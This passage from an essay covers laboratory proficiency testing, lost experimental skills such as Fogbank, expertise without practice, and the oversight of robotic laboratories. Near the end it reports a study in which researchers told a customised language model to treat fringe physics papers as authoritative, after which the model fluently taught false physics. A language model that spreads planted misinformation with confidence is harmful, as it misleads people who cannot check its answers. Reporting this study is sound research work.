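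A programme needs thousands of identical samples that will survive the post. Manufacturers may pool serum from many people, add substances to reach unusually high or low concentrations, and freeze-dry the result. These steps can change how a machine's chemicals react with the sample, even if the amount of glucose or cholesterol is exactly right. Chemists call this a matrix effect, where the matrix is everything in the sample except the substance they want to measure. A processed sample is commutable if different methods respond to it as they do to patients' samples.

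Suppose two machines both measure patients' cholesterol correctly. A processed sample contains 200 mg/dL, and machine A reads 200, but a preservative interferes with machine B, which reads 225. The current error limit for cholesterol is 10%, or 20 mg/dL here, so every laboratory using machine B would fail despite giving patients the right results. Comparing those laboratories only with one another avoids this, because their target becomes 225.

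Suppose that machine B also reads patients' cholesterol 25 mg/dL too high. The test results would be the same, and every laboratory using machine B would still pass. Nobody can tell from a non-commutable sample whether the machine misreads patients' samples or only the test sample. Grading within peer groups keeps laboratories from failing because of a fault in the test material, but it also hides a manufacturer's calibration error.

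The glucose laboratory could have benefited in the same way. If all users of its machine read 8% high, the peer average for the third sample would be about 136, and the laboratory's answer of 138 would be well within the limit. Adding more users of the machine would make the average more precise but no closer to the true value, just as adding identical robots cannot rule out a fault they all share.

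Small shared errors can matter a great deal when millions of people take a test. Westgard's *Quality of Laboratory Testing*, from a website on laboratory quality control, cites a study by the US standards institute and the Mayo Clinic that put the potential cost of calcium calibration errors of 0.1 to 0.5 mg/dL at $60 million to $199 million. The proficiency testing limit for calcium is still ±1.0 mg/dL, so all of these errors would pass even if the target value were exactly right. Most healthy adults have about 8.5 to 10.5 mg/dL, so the range of accepted answers is as wide as the normal range.

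One remedy is to send laboratories material that behaves like a patient's blood and grade their results against a reference method. CLN, a magazine for laboratory professionals, describes such accuracy-based surveys as a possible new paradigm for the field. CAP designed its *2003 fresh frozen human serum sample* to have no matrix effects and graded each answer twice, against the laboratory's peers for regulators and against a reference method for the laboratory's own information. A laboratory could pass the peer grading and fail the reference grading, but only the peer grading counted towards accreditation.

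The more informative grade had no penalty attached, which is fair to a laboratory that used its machine as the manufacturer instructed, since it may be unable to correct the factory calibration. Fresh frozen serum is harder to ship than dried serum and harder to obtain at extreme concentrations, so it cannot easily replace every processed sample.

Tissue typing has the same difficulty. Laboratories use coated beads from two manufacturers to look for antibodies that might attack a transplant. Results from the two kinds of bead are hard to compare, so testing schemes analyse them separately. Doxiadis and Lehmann object that such testing shows how well a laboratory performs relative to others, but not whether its result would lead to the right decision about an organ. They would rather test the decision itself by asking laboratories which donor proteins a patient must avoid.

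Checking results with a second method can reveal errors that comparisons within one method would miss. In the early 1990s, researchers used DNA-based typing to check typing results that laboratories had obtained with antibodies, and found that 25% of the results for one group of HLA proteins were wrong.

### Open and blind tests

Nearly all of this testing is open, meaning that laboratories know which samples are tests but not the correct results. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes two ways this can make laboratories look more accurate than they are in routine work. Some laboratories measure a test sample several times and report the average, but measure ordinary samples only once. Averaging four readings halves the random error. People may also take more care when they know they are being graded (the Hawthorne effect). There are anecdotal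 reports of laboratories halting other work and recalibrating their instruments for a test.

The American rules forbid extra repeats, but inspectors rely largely on records and signed statements to check compliance. Automation does not solve the problem either, because staff can clean and calibrate an analyser on the morning the test samples arrive, even though it processes every sample the same way.

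Blind samples avoid this by looking like ordinary patient samples. In 1985 the US Centers for Disease Control reported a test of 13 laboratories that screened urine for methadone clinics. The clinics submitted prepared samples as if they came from patients, and for several drugs the worst laboratories missed every positive sample. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests. Drug screening in the 1980s was unusually poor, so the result does not show how much performance on blind and known samples would differ for a modern glucose test.

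*Blind testing in firearms* notes that open tests in forensic laboratories arrive with different packaging and paperwork from real cases and may be too easy, so the results may overstate accuracy. In 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended blind testing as a more precise measure of a worker's accuracy.

The Houston Forensic Science Center then built a blind programme covering six areas, including drugs, fingerprints and firearms. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman et al., 2019) describes how staff first studied how evidence normally reached each section, so that invented cases would pass as real ones. Because these cases enter by the ordinary route, they test the whole system and not just the final measurement. Houston still runs the open tests that accreditation requires. A hospital could do something similar, but it would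 have to invent patients and doctors' orders and keep the false results out of medical records.

### Did testing make laboratories more accurate?

Laboratories have become more accurate since 1946, and several kinds of evidence link some of the improvement to proficiency testing. Westgard reports a CAP study in which laboratory directors investigated repeated failures. The directors found and corrected a technical problem, such as a fault in an instrument or method, in half of the investigations, and blamed the survey's format or materials for only 4.4% of the failures. A 1994 Wisconsin study found that laboratories tended to improve after an unsatisfactory result.

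The CAP finding is more convincing because it shows what people fixed, whereas some of the improvement in Wisconsin would have happened anyway. A laboratory with an 8% chance of failing each round will, after a failure, pass the next round 92% of the time without changing anything.

Hospitals in northwest Ethiopia also improved over time. *Performances and determinants of proficiency testing in clinical laboratory services* examined 3,807 graded samples and found that the failure rate fell from 40.3% in 2020 to 20.6% in 2022. Laboratories that took no corrective action after a failure had about seven times the odds of failing. Laboratories that reported a result without the proper unit had similarly raised odds, which suggests that part of the score measures paperwork. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without testing, and the pandemic may have disrupted work in 2020.

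*Five-Year Experience of the Groupe de Recherche Action en Santé (GRAS)* describes a research laboratory in Burkina Faso that credits outside testing with improving both its technologists' ability to recognise malaria parasites and the results from its automated machines. This is the laboratory's own account, but it is useful because the same scheme checked both the people and the machines.

Better instruments explain some of the long-term gains, and nobody can measure how much proficiency testing contributed because there is no way to rerun the past 80 years without it. The most defensible conclusion is that testing helps when a laboratory investigates its failures and has someone who can fix them, and that grades alone probably help much less.

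### What autonomous laboratories could borrow

A research laboratory makes many routine measurements, and outsiders could test those much as they test a hospital's.

| What the laboratory reports | Where a target value could come from | Would a test work? |
|---|---|---|
| How much protein a mixture made | Purified protein of known concentration | Yes |
| Which known crystal a powder contains | A compound already identified by a different method | Yes |
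| How strongly a drug affects a standard cell line | The average of several experienced laboratories | Partly, since they may share an error |
| Whether a new compound slows the growth of nerve cells | Nobody knows the answer yet | No |

For example, a chemist who planted known powders in the A-Lab's queue could send the same powders to every laboratory that uses automatic X-ray analysis. Five centres that tested the same drugs on the same cells were already close to running such a scheme. Their narrow range of dasatinib doses shows why a consensus is not always a good target.

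American testing programmes need at least ten participating laboratories to keep offering a test, and many research techniques have fewer than ten users. Doxiadis and Lehmann suggest short experimental schemes with a few participants for new methods, which would suit automated laboratories better. The CLIA rules also exempt research laboratories that do not report results for individual patients, so funders or journals would have to ask for the testing.

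Newer technology is not the main obstacle. In September 2026 the Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) cited a study that found very high agreement between laboratories sequencing genes in standardised cancer samples. The association's members develop such tests, so it has an interest in presenting them as reliable. The US government has asked for advice on updating CLIA, including on the use of AI. The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM, 2026) replied that AI tools should face the same validation and monitoring requirements as other laboratory tests.

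A programme can leave a sample ungraded when competent hospital laboratories disagree on it, but in research on new phenomena, the samples on which competent laboratories disagree are often the ones that matter. Grading laboratories against their average result would be worse than not grading them. If someone had graded the gravitational-wave groups of the early 1970s against their consensus, Weber would have correctly failed, but the first laboratory to detect a real effect would also fail.

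A hospital test also leaves out the decisions that make a laboratory autonomous, because the organisers have already chosen what to measure. The animal-diagnostics study tests a whole investigation. Veterinary laboratories have to identify an unknown poison, so their choice of tests matters as well as their measurements. An outsider could likewise give an autonomous laboratory a problem that chemists had solved but not published, and grade how it reached the answer. That would test the laboratory's general competence but would not confirm its next discovery.

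### The skills behind the answer key

Proficiency testing spares thousands of laboratories from repeating measurements by hand because a few people still do the difficult work. One reference method for glucose starts by adding a known amount of glucose made with a heavier form of carbon. A mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by mass, then compares the ordinary and heavy forms. In the simplest case,

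amount in the sample = amount of heavy glucose added × measured ratio

If a chemist adds 100 micrograms and the ratio is 1.26, the sample contains 126 micrograms. A machine takes the measurement, but the answer also depends on pure materials, accurate weighing and thorough mixing. Other people have to make samples that stay uniform and stable in the post, and someone in each laboratory has to know the equipment well enough to find the cause of a failure.

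American rules test people's skill directly in one field, the examination of Pap smears, which are slides used to look for early signs of cervical cancer. Everyone who examines them must take a test each year, reading ten slides within two hours and scoring at least 90%. Anyone who fails three times in succession must stop reading smears, complete at least 35 hours of training and pass a test of 20 slides before starting again. A similar test could show whether the people who supervise an automated X-ray laboratory can still recognise a bad analysis.

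But a testing scheme cannot preserve a skill that laboratories have stopped using. Before some transplants, laboratories mix a patient's serum with a donor's cells to see whether antibodies kill them. Some regions still rely on this test for the final decision, while others have abandoned it. Doxiadis and Lehmann report that expertise in it has steadily declined since DNA-based typing arrived. They expected ready-made trays of frozen cells to become unavailable for diagnosis in Europe from 2025, and wrote that European regulations made it difficult for laboratories to set up their own versions again. As fewer laboratories perform the test, fewer can take part in a scheme to check it.

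## Recovering an experimental skill that is no longer practised

Tissue-typing laboratories that have stopped mixing patients' serum with donors' cells might need to relearn the test. The argument about autonomous laboratories rests on the assumption that relearning it would be hard, because a skill survives only while people practise it. The best evidence on this comes from attempts to recover lapsed skills and from a debate over whether a country could forget how to design nuclear weapons.

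### Joule's paddle wheel

In the 1840s James Joule, whose family owned a brewery in Salford, measured how much mechanical work it takes to warm water. Falling weights turned a paddle inside a copper vessel, and the churning heated the water slightly. Joule's 1850 paper gives the averages from 40 runs. The weights did about 6,067 foot-pounds of work (one foot-pound lifts a pound by a foot), and the heat would have warmed 7.84 pounds of water by 1 °F. The work needed to warm one pound by one degree was therefore

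6,067 / 7.84 ≈ 774 foot-pounds

Joule settled on 772 after small corrections, and the modern value is about 778.

The vessel held about 13 pounds of water, so its temperature rose by just over half a degree. An error of a hundredth of a degree would have changed the answer by nearly 2%. Joule claimed to read a thermometer by eye to a two-hundredth of a degree, and attributed this to constant practice.

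Someone repeating Joule's measurement would have his paper, with its drawings and tables, and the original vessel, which survives according to the Science Museum Group's *Mechanical equivalent of heat apparatus*. Later descriptions are less helpful. Textbooks often leave out the vessel's fixed vanes, without which the paddle would mostly swing the water round instead of heating it.

The historian Heinz Otto Sibum rebuilt Joule's apparatus and did the experiment himself. *Reworking the mechanical value of heat* (Sibum, 1995) examines the skill that Joule's paper left out, which Sibum calls gestural knowledge. A lecture at the Swiss university EPFL on repeating the experiment traces part of that skill to brewing, which gave people practical experience of measuring heat. Joule had grown up among brewers, but most of his readers had not, and he had trouble getting his work across to others.

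Sibum's reconstruction came nearly 150 years after Joule's paper, and nobody was waiting for the result. He also knew the correct value, 778. A person who rebuilds the apparatus and gets 700 knows that something is wrong, and can keep changing how they handle the weights and thermometer. But reaching 778 would show only that they had a skill that works, which might not be the skill Joule used.

### Fogbank

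Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, needed more Fogbank to refurbish old warheads. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, the agency had kept few records when it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left. The agency had also dismantled the production plant, except for a small pilot plant.

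The agency saw the danger and planned to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile and develop a substitute material as a fallback. It carried out little of this on time. It dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The pilot plant ran out of money in 2003. Work there resumed the next year, but the agency did less than it had intended. The new plant opened about a year late, which cut the two years set aside for relearning the process to about one. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems.

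TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises a Los Alamos journal's account of what had gone wrong. The engineers had rebuilt the process from historical records, and the new Fogbank came out purer than the old. But the warheads needed an impurity that the original process had left in. The engineers changed the process to put the impurity back, and the agency recertified it in 2008.

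The original makers of Fogbank did not know that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded its importance, and interviewing them in retirement would probably not have revealed it. Collins calls this unrecognised knowledge, and the TEA laser builders' short leads are another example. An unbroken line of apprentices might have kept making good Fogbank without learning why it worked, but only as long as nobody made the ingredients purer.

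In a statement that appears in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency says that it "did not lose the recipe" and that any new plant for a complex material has such difficulties. It accepts that retirements made the job harder. The agency had an interest in looking competent, but the two accounts are similar, since it may well have had a recipe that omitted the impurity.

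The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, eight years after the programme began and a year late. Lost knowledge explains only part of the delay, since GAO points out that the new plant's late opening matches it almost exactly. Still, the agency's first emergency effort to fix the bad batches failed. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, therefore understates the problem in *Curating the Stockpile* when it concludes that the agency simply needed to give Fogbank some emphasis.

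The overrun came to $69 million. The agency spent $22 million of this solving the production problems, which involved relearning a skill, and $23 million on a revived project to develop the substitute. The other $24 million kept an assembly plant on standby, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills.

Nobody could confirm the new Fogbank with a full nuclear test because the United States had stopped testing in 1992. The agency checked it against design requirements and declared it at least as good as the original. Engineers could compare the two because old warheads still contained the original material.

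Better records can help. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that staff at another closed weapons plant, Rocky Flats, documented every process in detail, and those records still guide decisions.

### Could weapons design be forgotten?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that nuclear weapons could in a limited sense be uninvented, contrary to a common assumption. If design stopped and the designers trained no successors, much of the skill would be lost even though the textbook physics survived. A later generation would have to reinvent part of the work instead of copying it.

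Recovering a skill could be as hard as acquiring it the first time, according to an argument reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The book gives the example of archaeologists who have taught themselves to make stone tools. Their tools work, but no one can be fully sure that the archaeologists strike the stone as their ancestors did.

Part of the evidence is that the first designers badly underestimated the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would lead the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. Within three years of opening, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff.

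The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* describes how a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on it. Missing skill is not the only possible cause of these delays. The Soviet Union, for example, also had to produce the nuclear material in a country ruined by war.

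The three-year pause in US nuclear testing from 1958 is more telling for automated science, because weapon designers could not check their computer programs against tests. Designers who were there told MacKenzie and Spinardi that colleagues came to trust the programs more and more, especially once senior people had left. One said that people began to believe the programs were "absolutely true". After testing resumed, an experiment showed that the designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons.

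MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to exaggerate their conclusion. People would know that the task was possible, which would encourage them and help them focus their efforts. Workers in related industries would have some of the relevant skills. A later programme might not need to follow the elaborate path of earlier ones.

The strongest challenge comes from *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), by an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos. By then many of the most experienced designers had left, yet the weapons programmes were "remarkably healthy", and the laboratories expected to approve a new design without a nuclear test. The government was spending billions of dollars a year on simulations and experiments to replace the tests. The anthropologist argues that MacKenzie and Spinardi paid too little attention to community and identity, which gave people a reason to keep the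 work going and find new ways of doing it.

Not all staff were so confident. A senior engineer worried that younger colleagues might be unable to run a test if asked to, and wanted to know "how do you save a dying culture?" The programmes' good health shows that an institution can keep people's trust after it stops practising a skill, but not that the skill has survived. The paper also came from Sandia, another of the weapons laboratories, which has reason to present the laboratories' work as sound.

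Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that could make disarmament hard to reverse. A paper quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* warns that, because of this erosion, a country that disarmed and counted on rebuilding quickly might find its old abilities "terribly hard to re-learn".

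### What made recovery possible

Scientists recovered both Joule's measurement and the ability to make Fogbank, so a skill can be recovered after people stop practising it. The table compares what helped in each case with what a scientist would have if a robot had discovered a faint new effect in an experiment nobody had ever done by hand.

| What helps | Joule's measurement | Fogbank | A robot's new effect |
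|---|---|---|---|
| A known correct result | The modern value | Design requirements and the old material | None |
| Surviving materials | The paper and the vessel | Some records, a pilot plant and old warheads | The program, the logs and perhaps the robot |
| People with neighbouring skills | Makers and users of scientific instruments | Scientists and engineers at several weapons sites | Robot engineers, and whoever still works at a bench |
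| Money and time | No deadline | Eight years and large overruns | Whatever a doubter can raise |

Knowing what the result should be matters most, because it lets people relearn a skill by trial and error without a teacher. The engineers remaking Fogbank knew after every failed batch that they had not finished. Someone who fails to reproduce an effect reported by an autonomous laboratory learns much less, because they face the experimenter's regress and cannot tell whether they did the experiment badly or the effect does not exist. Relearning therefore works worst for new and disputed results.

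Having a living expert somewhere is not enough to recover a skill, either. Western groups took about 20 years to match Moscow's sapphire measurements, although people in Moscow could make them the whole time.

The amount spent on recovering a skill partly reflects how much somebody wants it back. The United States spent tens of millions of dollars on one material because its warheads depended on it. Few scientists could raise that much to check someone else's finding, so a skill that people could recover in principle may stay lost.

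### Learning without a teacher

Language models are another possible source of instruction when no expert is available. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the largest public trial of its kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no lessons in technique, and had to work out for themselves which methods and materials to use for standard biology tasks, such as measuring small volumes and growing cells.

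Hong and colleagues randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models. Assessors who did not know each person's group judged the results.

Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it finished the main sequence of tasks. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also tended to succeed about six days sooner.

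AI helped more with getting started. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. On one harder task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

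This does not settle whether instruction can replace apprenticeship, because no group had a human teacher. But more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells from websites, videos and repeated attempts, so apprenticeship is clearly not the only way to learn a bench technique. Growing cells, however, is a common procedure with many videos and a clear test of success. An abandoned technique would have fewer videos, and the models would have had less to learn from.

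The completion rate was low partly because beginners had only eight weeks to learn several techniques alone. The technician who matched the old drug results in the five-centre study was also a beginner, but trained beside people who had spent years on the experiment. A trial that compared a teacher, an AI model and both together would be more informative. Earlier hands-on trials of AI help had ten people or fewer, too few to provide the missing evidence. AI models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the finding of a modest benefit may be out of date. Video is probably still popular, and laboratories could film people doing a technique before robots take it over.

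### When only a robot has the skill

In some ways, it is better to learn a skill from a working robot than from a retired scientist. People can rerun the robot, film it from any angle, read the forces and speeds it used, and stop it halfway through to examine the sample. A biologist learning microinjection by hand could start with the Autoinjector's best pressure and depth.

Slowing a robot down to show a technique is less useful when the sample keeps changing. At half speed, Maholo would leave cells in trypsin for longer, which would make it a different procedure. Watching the robot also helps little when a person can't reproduce the movement, as with Maholo's pipette jets.

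There may also be no retired practitioner to ask if software found the settings by searching. The people closest to the method are then the engineers who decided what the software could vary, and they may not know why the best settings work. A scientist can ask a language model why it chose a step, but would still need to test the answer.

Another risk, suggested by Fogbank, is that a robot's success may depend on an impurity in one supplier's chemical. The robot would then fail once the supplier cleaned up its process. A person copying the robot's settings with the purer chemical would fail too, and might wrongly blame their own technique. Keeping samples of the original materials would let later scientists test whether the new batch was the problem.

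Robots also go out of use. A robot's program is much less informative once the manufacturer has stopped making the parts and nobody can open the file. Laboratories could keep an old machine running, much as at least part of the pilot plant survived, or pay a few people to keep doing the experiment by hand. Both options cost money every year but are useful only if a dispute arises.

### Checking with a simpler method

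Copying the robot may be the wrong aim. Physicists who doubted Joule's number did not need his skill at reading a thermometer, because they could measure the same quantity in another way. In one later apparatus, whose users must learn a different procedure from Joule's, a belt rubs against a rotating cylinder of water. The number of turns gives the work, and the rise in temperature gives the heat. The University of Flensburg's *Determination of the Mechanical Equivalent of Heat* reports that a former student worked out how to operate one and got within about 0.5% of the modern value.

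A different method is also more independent, but it is usually less precise. Suppose a robot reports that a compound slows cell growth, and a person checks this by hand with measurements that typically scatter by an amount σ. If the person makes n measurements with the compound and n without, the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages is σ√(2/n). For a real difference δ to be three times as large as that uncertainty, they need

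n = 18 (σ / δ)²

With a scatter of 20%, checking a 50% effect takes about three measurements in each group, an afternoon's work, while checking a 5% effect takes 288 in each group. Few people would do that by hand, and a small bias in their technique could still hide the effect or produce a false one.

Simple methods are therefore good at checking large effects but poor at checking faint ones. Sometimes people can make an effect larger, for example by raising the dose, although a high dose may act on the cells differently. If that fails, the best check may be a second machine that works on a different principle.

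An alternative is not always cheaper, either. The Fogbank substitute cost $23 million to develop, slightly more than fixing Fogbank. The agency kept using Fogbank after solving the problems with it, because it wanted all the warheads of that type to match.

If a check by hand failed to reproduce a robot's result, the robot's defenders could still say, as Collins would expect, that the manual method was too crude. Their objection would be stronger if they had said beforehand how large an effect a person with a pipette should see.

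## Judging experiments without being able to perform them

Checking a robot's result, even by a simpler method, means doing an experiment, but most scientific judgement is made without one. A journal's referee decides whether to believe a paper without repeating the work, and the director of a large project approves equipment they could not build. If people can judge experiments they could never perform, the loss of manual skill may matter less than the argument about autonomous laboratories suggests.

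### Two kinds of expertise

Interactional expertise is Collins's term for the ability to discuss and judge a specialism fluently without being able to practise it. People acquire it by talking with practitioners for a long time. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work.

From the mid-1990s, Collins went to nearly every conference and workshop that gravitational-wave physicists held, and talked physics with them over meals. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) recalls that he could not do a calculation, contribute to papers or help build the apparatus, but could make reasonable technical judgements.

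*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) includes part of an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, then LIGO's director. Barish thought LIGO's four-kilometre detectors would be sensitive enough because a 40-metre prototype was already nearly quiet enough, and making it 100 times as long would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the larger detectors would need to get enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that adding it could introduce new noise, though only of a kind he thought hard work would remove. Collins was drawing on a LIGO scientist's doubts, but he still had to know which question to ask.

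Collins and the sociologist Robert Evans propose that, in any test of language alone, someone with enough interactional expertise could be indistinguishable from a practitioner. They call this a bold conjecture. Experiments summarised in Cardiff University's *Publications* give it some support. Colour-blind people, having heard others talk about colour all their lives, could pass as people with normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch could not pass as people who have it, probably because they had spent little time with those who do.

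Being near the work may also help. The same page describes interpreters who spent more than 30 years helping a Japanese steel company pass its technology to a Brazilian one. They became fluent in steelmaking without making steel, but they often worked near people who did, and researchers know little about how much this helped.

### Passing as a physicist

In a test reported in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and a physicist from the field each answered them. Nine other physicists read the answers and tried to pick out Collins. Seven could not tell, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

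Those numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because an undecided judge has not been fooled and two judges guessing at random would both be wrong a quarter of the time. The organisers also banned mathematical questions, left out personal ones and removed clues to writing style.

Collins later took a more demanding test, after several years of attending only about one meeting a year. A physicist set eight new questions, one of which asked how ten times more laser power would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies. Markers scored each anonymous answer from 1 to 4, so totals could range from 8 to 32.

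| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 | 28 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 | 11 |

Collins scored close to the specialists and well above other physicists who worked alongside them. The marks he gave matter more for oversight, because marking an answer means judging it. Like the specialists, he gave the gravitational-wave physicists much higher marks than the other two groups. The two social scientists in the middle column gave everyone similar marks, so they could hardly tell experts from non-experts.

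His marking also showed that some of his knowledge was out of date. One question asked why physicists might build a detector underground. Part of the answer is that moving air and ground change the gravitational pull on the mirrors. Collins thought air was the main problem, which had been the accepted view ten years earlier. Physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more, but he had missed the change and thought they were wrong.

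Both tests assessed only how Collins talked about the field. Neither required him to look at a detector and say whether it was behaving normally, or to make a judgement like telling from a band of fat whether a sapphire crystal had enough grease. They also tested only one unusually dedicated person in one field, and Collins and Evans accept that most researchers could not spend so long among the people they study.

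### Overseeing robots by asking questions

An overseer with interactional expertise in cell biology would need to ask whether the software had counted dead cells as living, or whether the untreated cells had received the same amount of solvent as the treated ones, but would not need to grow cells. One practitioner could teach many people to ask such questions, so a field might need only a few practitioners to keep many competent judges.

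Large scientific projects already depend on directors who make technical decisions in sciences where they have done no research. Collins and Gary Sanders discussed this problem in interviews with two such directors, who relied partly on interactional expertise but also on what Collins calls referred expertise, the experience of having worked in another science. The two directors are therefore weak evidence that someone who has never done any research could do the same job.

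Collins also limits what such a judge should decide. He thought that, however well he argued about LIGO's noise, the decision belonged to Barish, who had to act on it and take responsibility if it was wrong. He suggested that outsiders with interactional expertise might deserve more influence if the public's health were at stake, because they could point out doubts that specialists had learned to ignore. On this view, the overseer of a robotic laboratory would question its results, but practising scientists would still be needed to decide what to conclude.

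Learning to judge experiments also depends on contact with people who perform them. Collins and Evans suggest that a specialism's language would wither or become distorted among people who lost contact with its practitioners. They say the idea still needs testing, and it has at least one critic, but Collins's own mistake about underground detectors is consistent with it.

### When the last practitioner retires

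Suppose robots took over the routine work of injecting single brain cells long ago, and Ana is the last biologist who can do it by hand. Ben has shared a laboratory with her for 15 years without injecting a cell. After Ana retires, Ben trains Chloe, who never meets Ana. A robotic laboratory then reports that a gene makes brain cells divide early, and its rivals suspect that the robot's needle is injuring the cells.

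Ana could have injected some cells herself and looked at the results. Ben can't, but he has heard her complain for years about cells that swell after a bad injection, so he asks about swelling. He also remembers which laboratories she thought were careless.

Ten years later, the robots use finer needles and a different kind of tissue. Swelling may now mean something else, and Ben could reject a good result as confidently as Collins marked down a correct answer. Collins thought a short conversation could fill most of his technical gaps. For a while Ben can phone Ana, but she hasn't used the new needles, and eventually he will have nobody to call.

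Chloe knows to ask about swelling, but not how much is too much, which Ben knew only from Ana's reactions. She can still check the robot's success rate, ask for control cells injected with a harmless dye, and compare the result with that of a differently designed robot. If a chemical test for injured cells exists, she can settle the dispute without any of Ana's skill. But she is much less likely to notice a kind of damage that nobody has listed.

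She also knows less about whom to believe. In 1996 Weber published a paper linking his old detections to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because physicists no longer took Weber's claims seriously. Yet the paper looked respectable, and in 2015 it still passed a physics preprint server's automatic screening. Collins found this knowledge of people harder to recover than his technical knowledge. Of the 45 people who e-mailed about the 2015 detection in its first days, he knew only about 20, whereas a few years earlier he might have known 40.

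The story is bleakest if nobody films Ana, writes down what she says or tries to relearn the technique.

### Learning from the robots' operators

Ben and Chloe could talk to the people who run the robots. Operators calibrate the needles, see the failures and have their own working language, so an outsider could become fluent in robotic injection as Collins became fluent in gravitational-wave physics. For most questions about a robot's results, their advice would be more useful than Ana's. An operator is more likely to know, for example, why the Autoinjector's success rate changed between tests at the same settings.

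But if every cell the robot injects swells slightly, the operators may come to think slight swelling is normal, and so will everyone who learns from them. Ana could have told them that cells injected by hand did not swell. Operators can replace her fluency, but they can't provide that independent comparison.

An AI system could preserve some of what Ana knows if it learned from what she says at work. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) imagine placing a language model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their conversation, much as Collins did. Chloe could question such a system years after Ana had gone. Its answers could draw on what Ana had said, though not necessarily on what she did without mentioning it, and its advice would go out of date like Ben's unless it kept learning from new experiments.

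Chloe would also need a way to tell a good explanation from a fluent bad one. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, spent about ten hours choosing ten fringe papers on gravitational waves, then gave them to a customised version of GPT-5.1 and told it to treat them as authoritative. The model explained, fluently and in detail, that the waves are not ripples in spacetime. Two physicists scored its answers between 0 and 2 out of 10, while the ordinary model scored between 6 and 10.

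According to the paper, its non-physicist authors could not have spotted the difference without help. Since they include Collins, this is surprising for gravitational waves, though less so for the other topic, a constant in atomic physics. The team sabotaged the model, and the ordinary version answered well. The experiment therefore shows that someone who relies on an AI's explanations needs to know who configured it or have another way to check them.

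### Collins's case against the machines

Collins has long argued that machines lack collective tacit knowledge, the kind people acquire by living in a society. His early criticisms were of programs that followed rules written by people. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepts that language models come much closer to human learning, because they pick up language from the way people use it. He thinks a gap remains because children first learn what is true and stable in a small group they trust, whereas a language model is first trained on text from the internet, where reliable and unreliable claims are mixed together, and its makers correct it afterwards.

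Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne apply this to research. They argue that new scientific knowledge starts as conversation in small groups of experts and is published later. Collins once asked gravitational-wave physicists why they would ignore a professional-looking paper that attacked their detectors. They answered that they had never heard of the author or the journal, and that they recognised the style of a crank. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by working together and through discussions that language models cannot join. They also argue that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people write more about the problems or correct the models by hand.

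The newest paper in the series, *More problems of large language models in comparison with human knowledge* (2026), by Collins, Thorne and two colleagues, sorts the models' failures into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to where the models get their information.

Collins and colleagues also asked several models to write up an invented LIGO discovery, the merger of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two pointed out that a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None pointed out that LIGO could not detect a merger with such a heavy black hole because the signal's frequency would be too low. This is a real failure of judgement, but the prompt asked for a paper, not an assessment, and some models might have identified more of the errors if asked to check the claim.

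### What AI systems can already do

AI systems have since proved theorems that no person had proved, and they could not have found those proofs in anything people had written, so more text cannot be the whole explanation for their improvement. But a computer can check a proof line by line, which makes success as easy to recognize as it is with a TEA laser, whereas a disputed experiment has no such clear test.

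Laboratory work gives more direct evidence. People set the goals for Google's prototype, for GPT-5 at Ginkgo and for the agents in Toronto, but the systems made some of the practical decisions a junior scientist would make, such as what to put in each well or how to move a plate.

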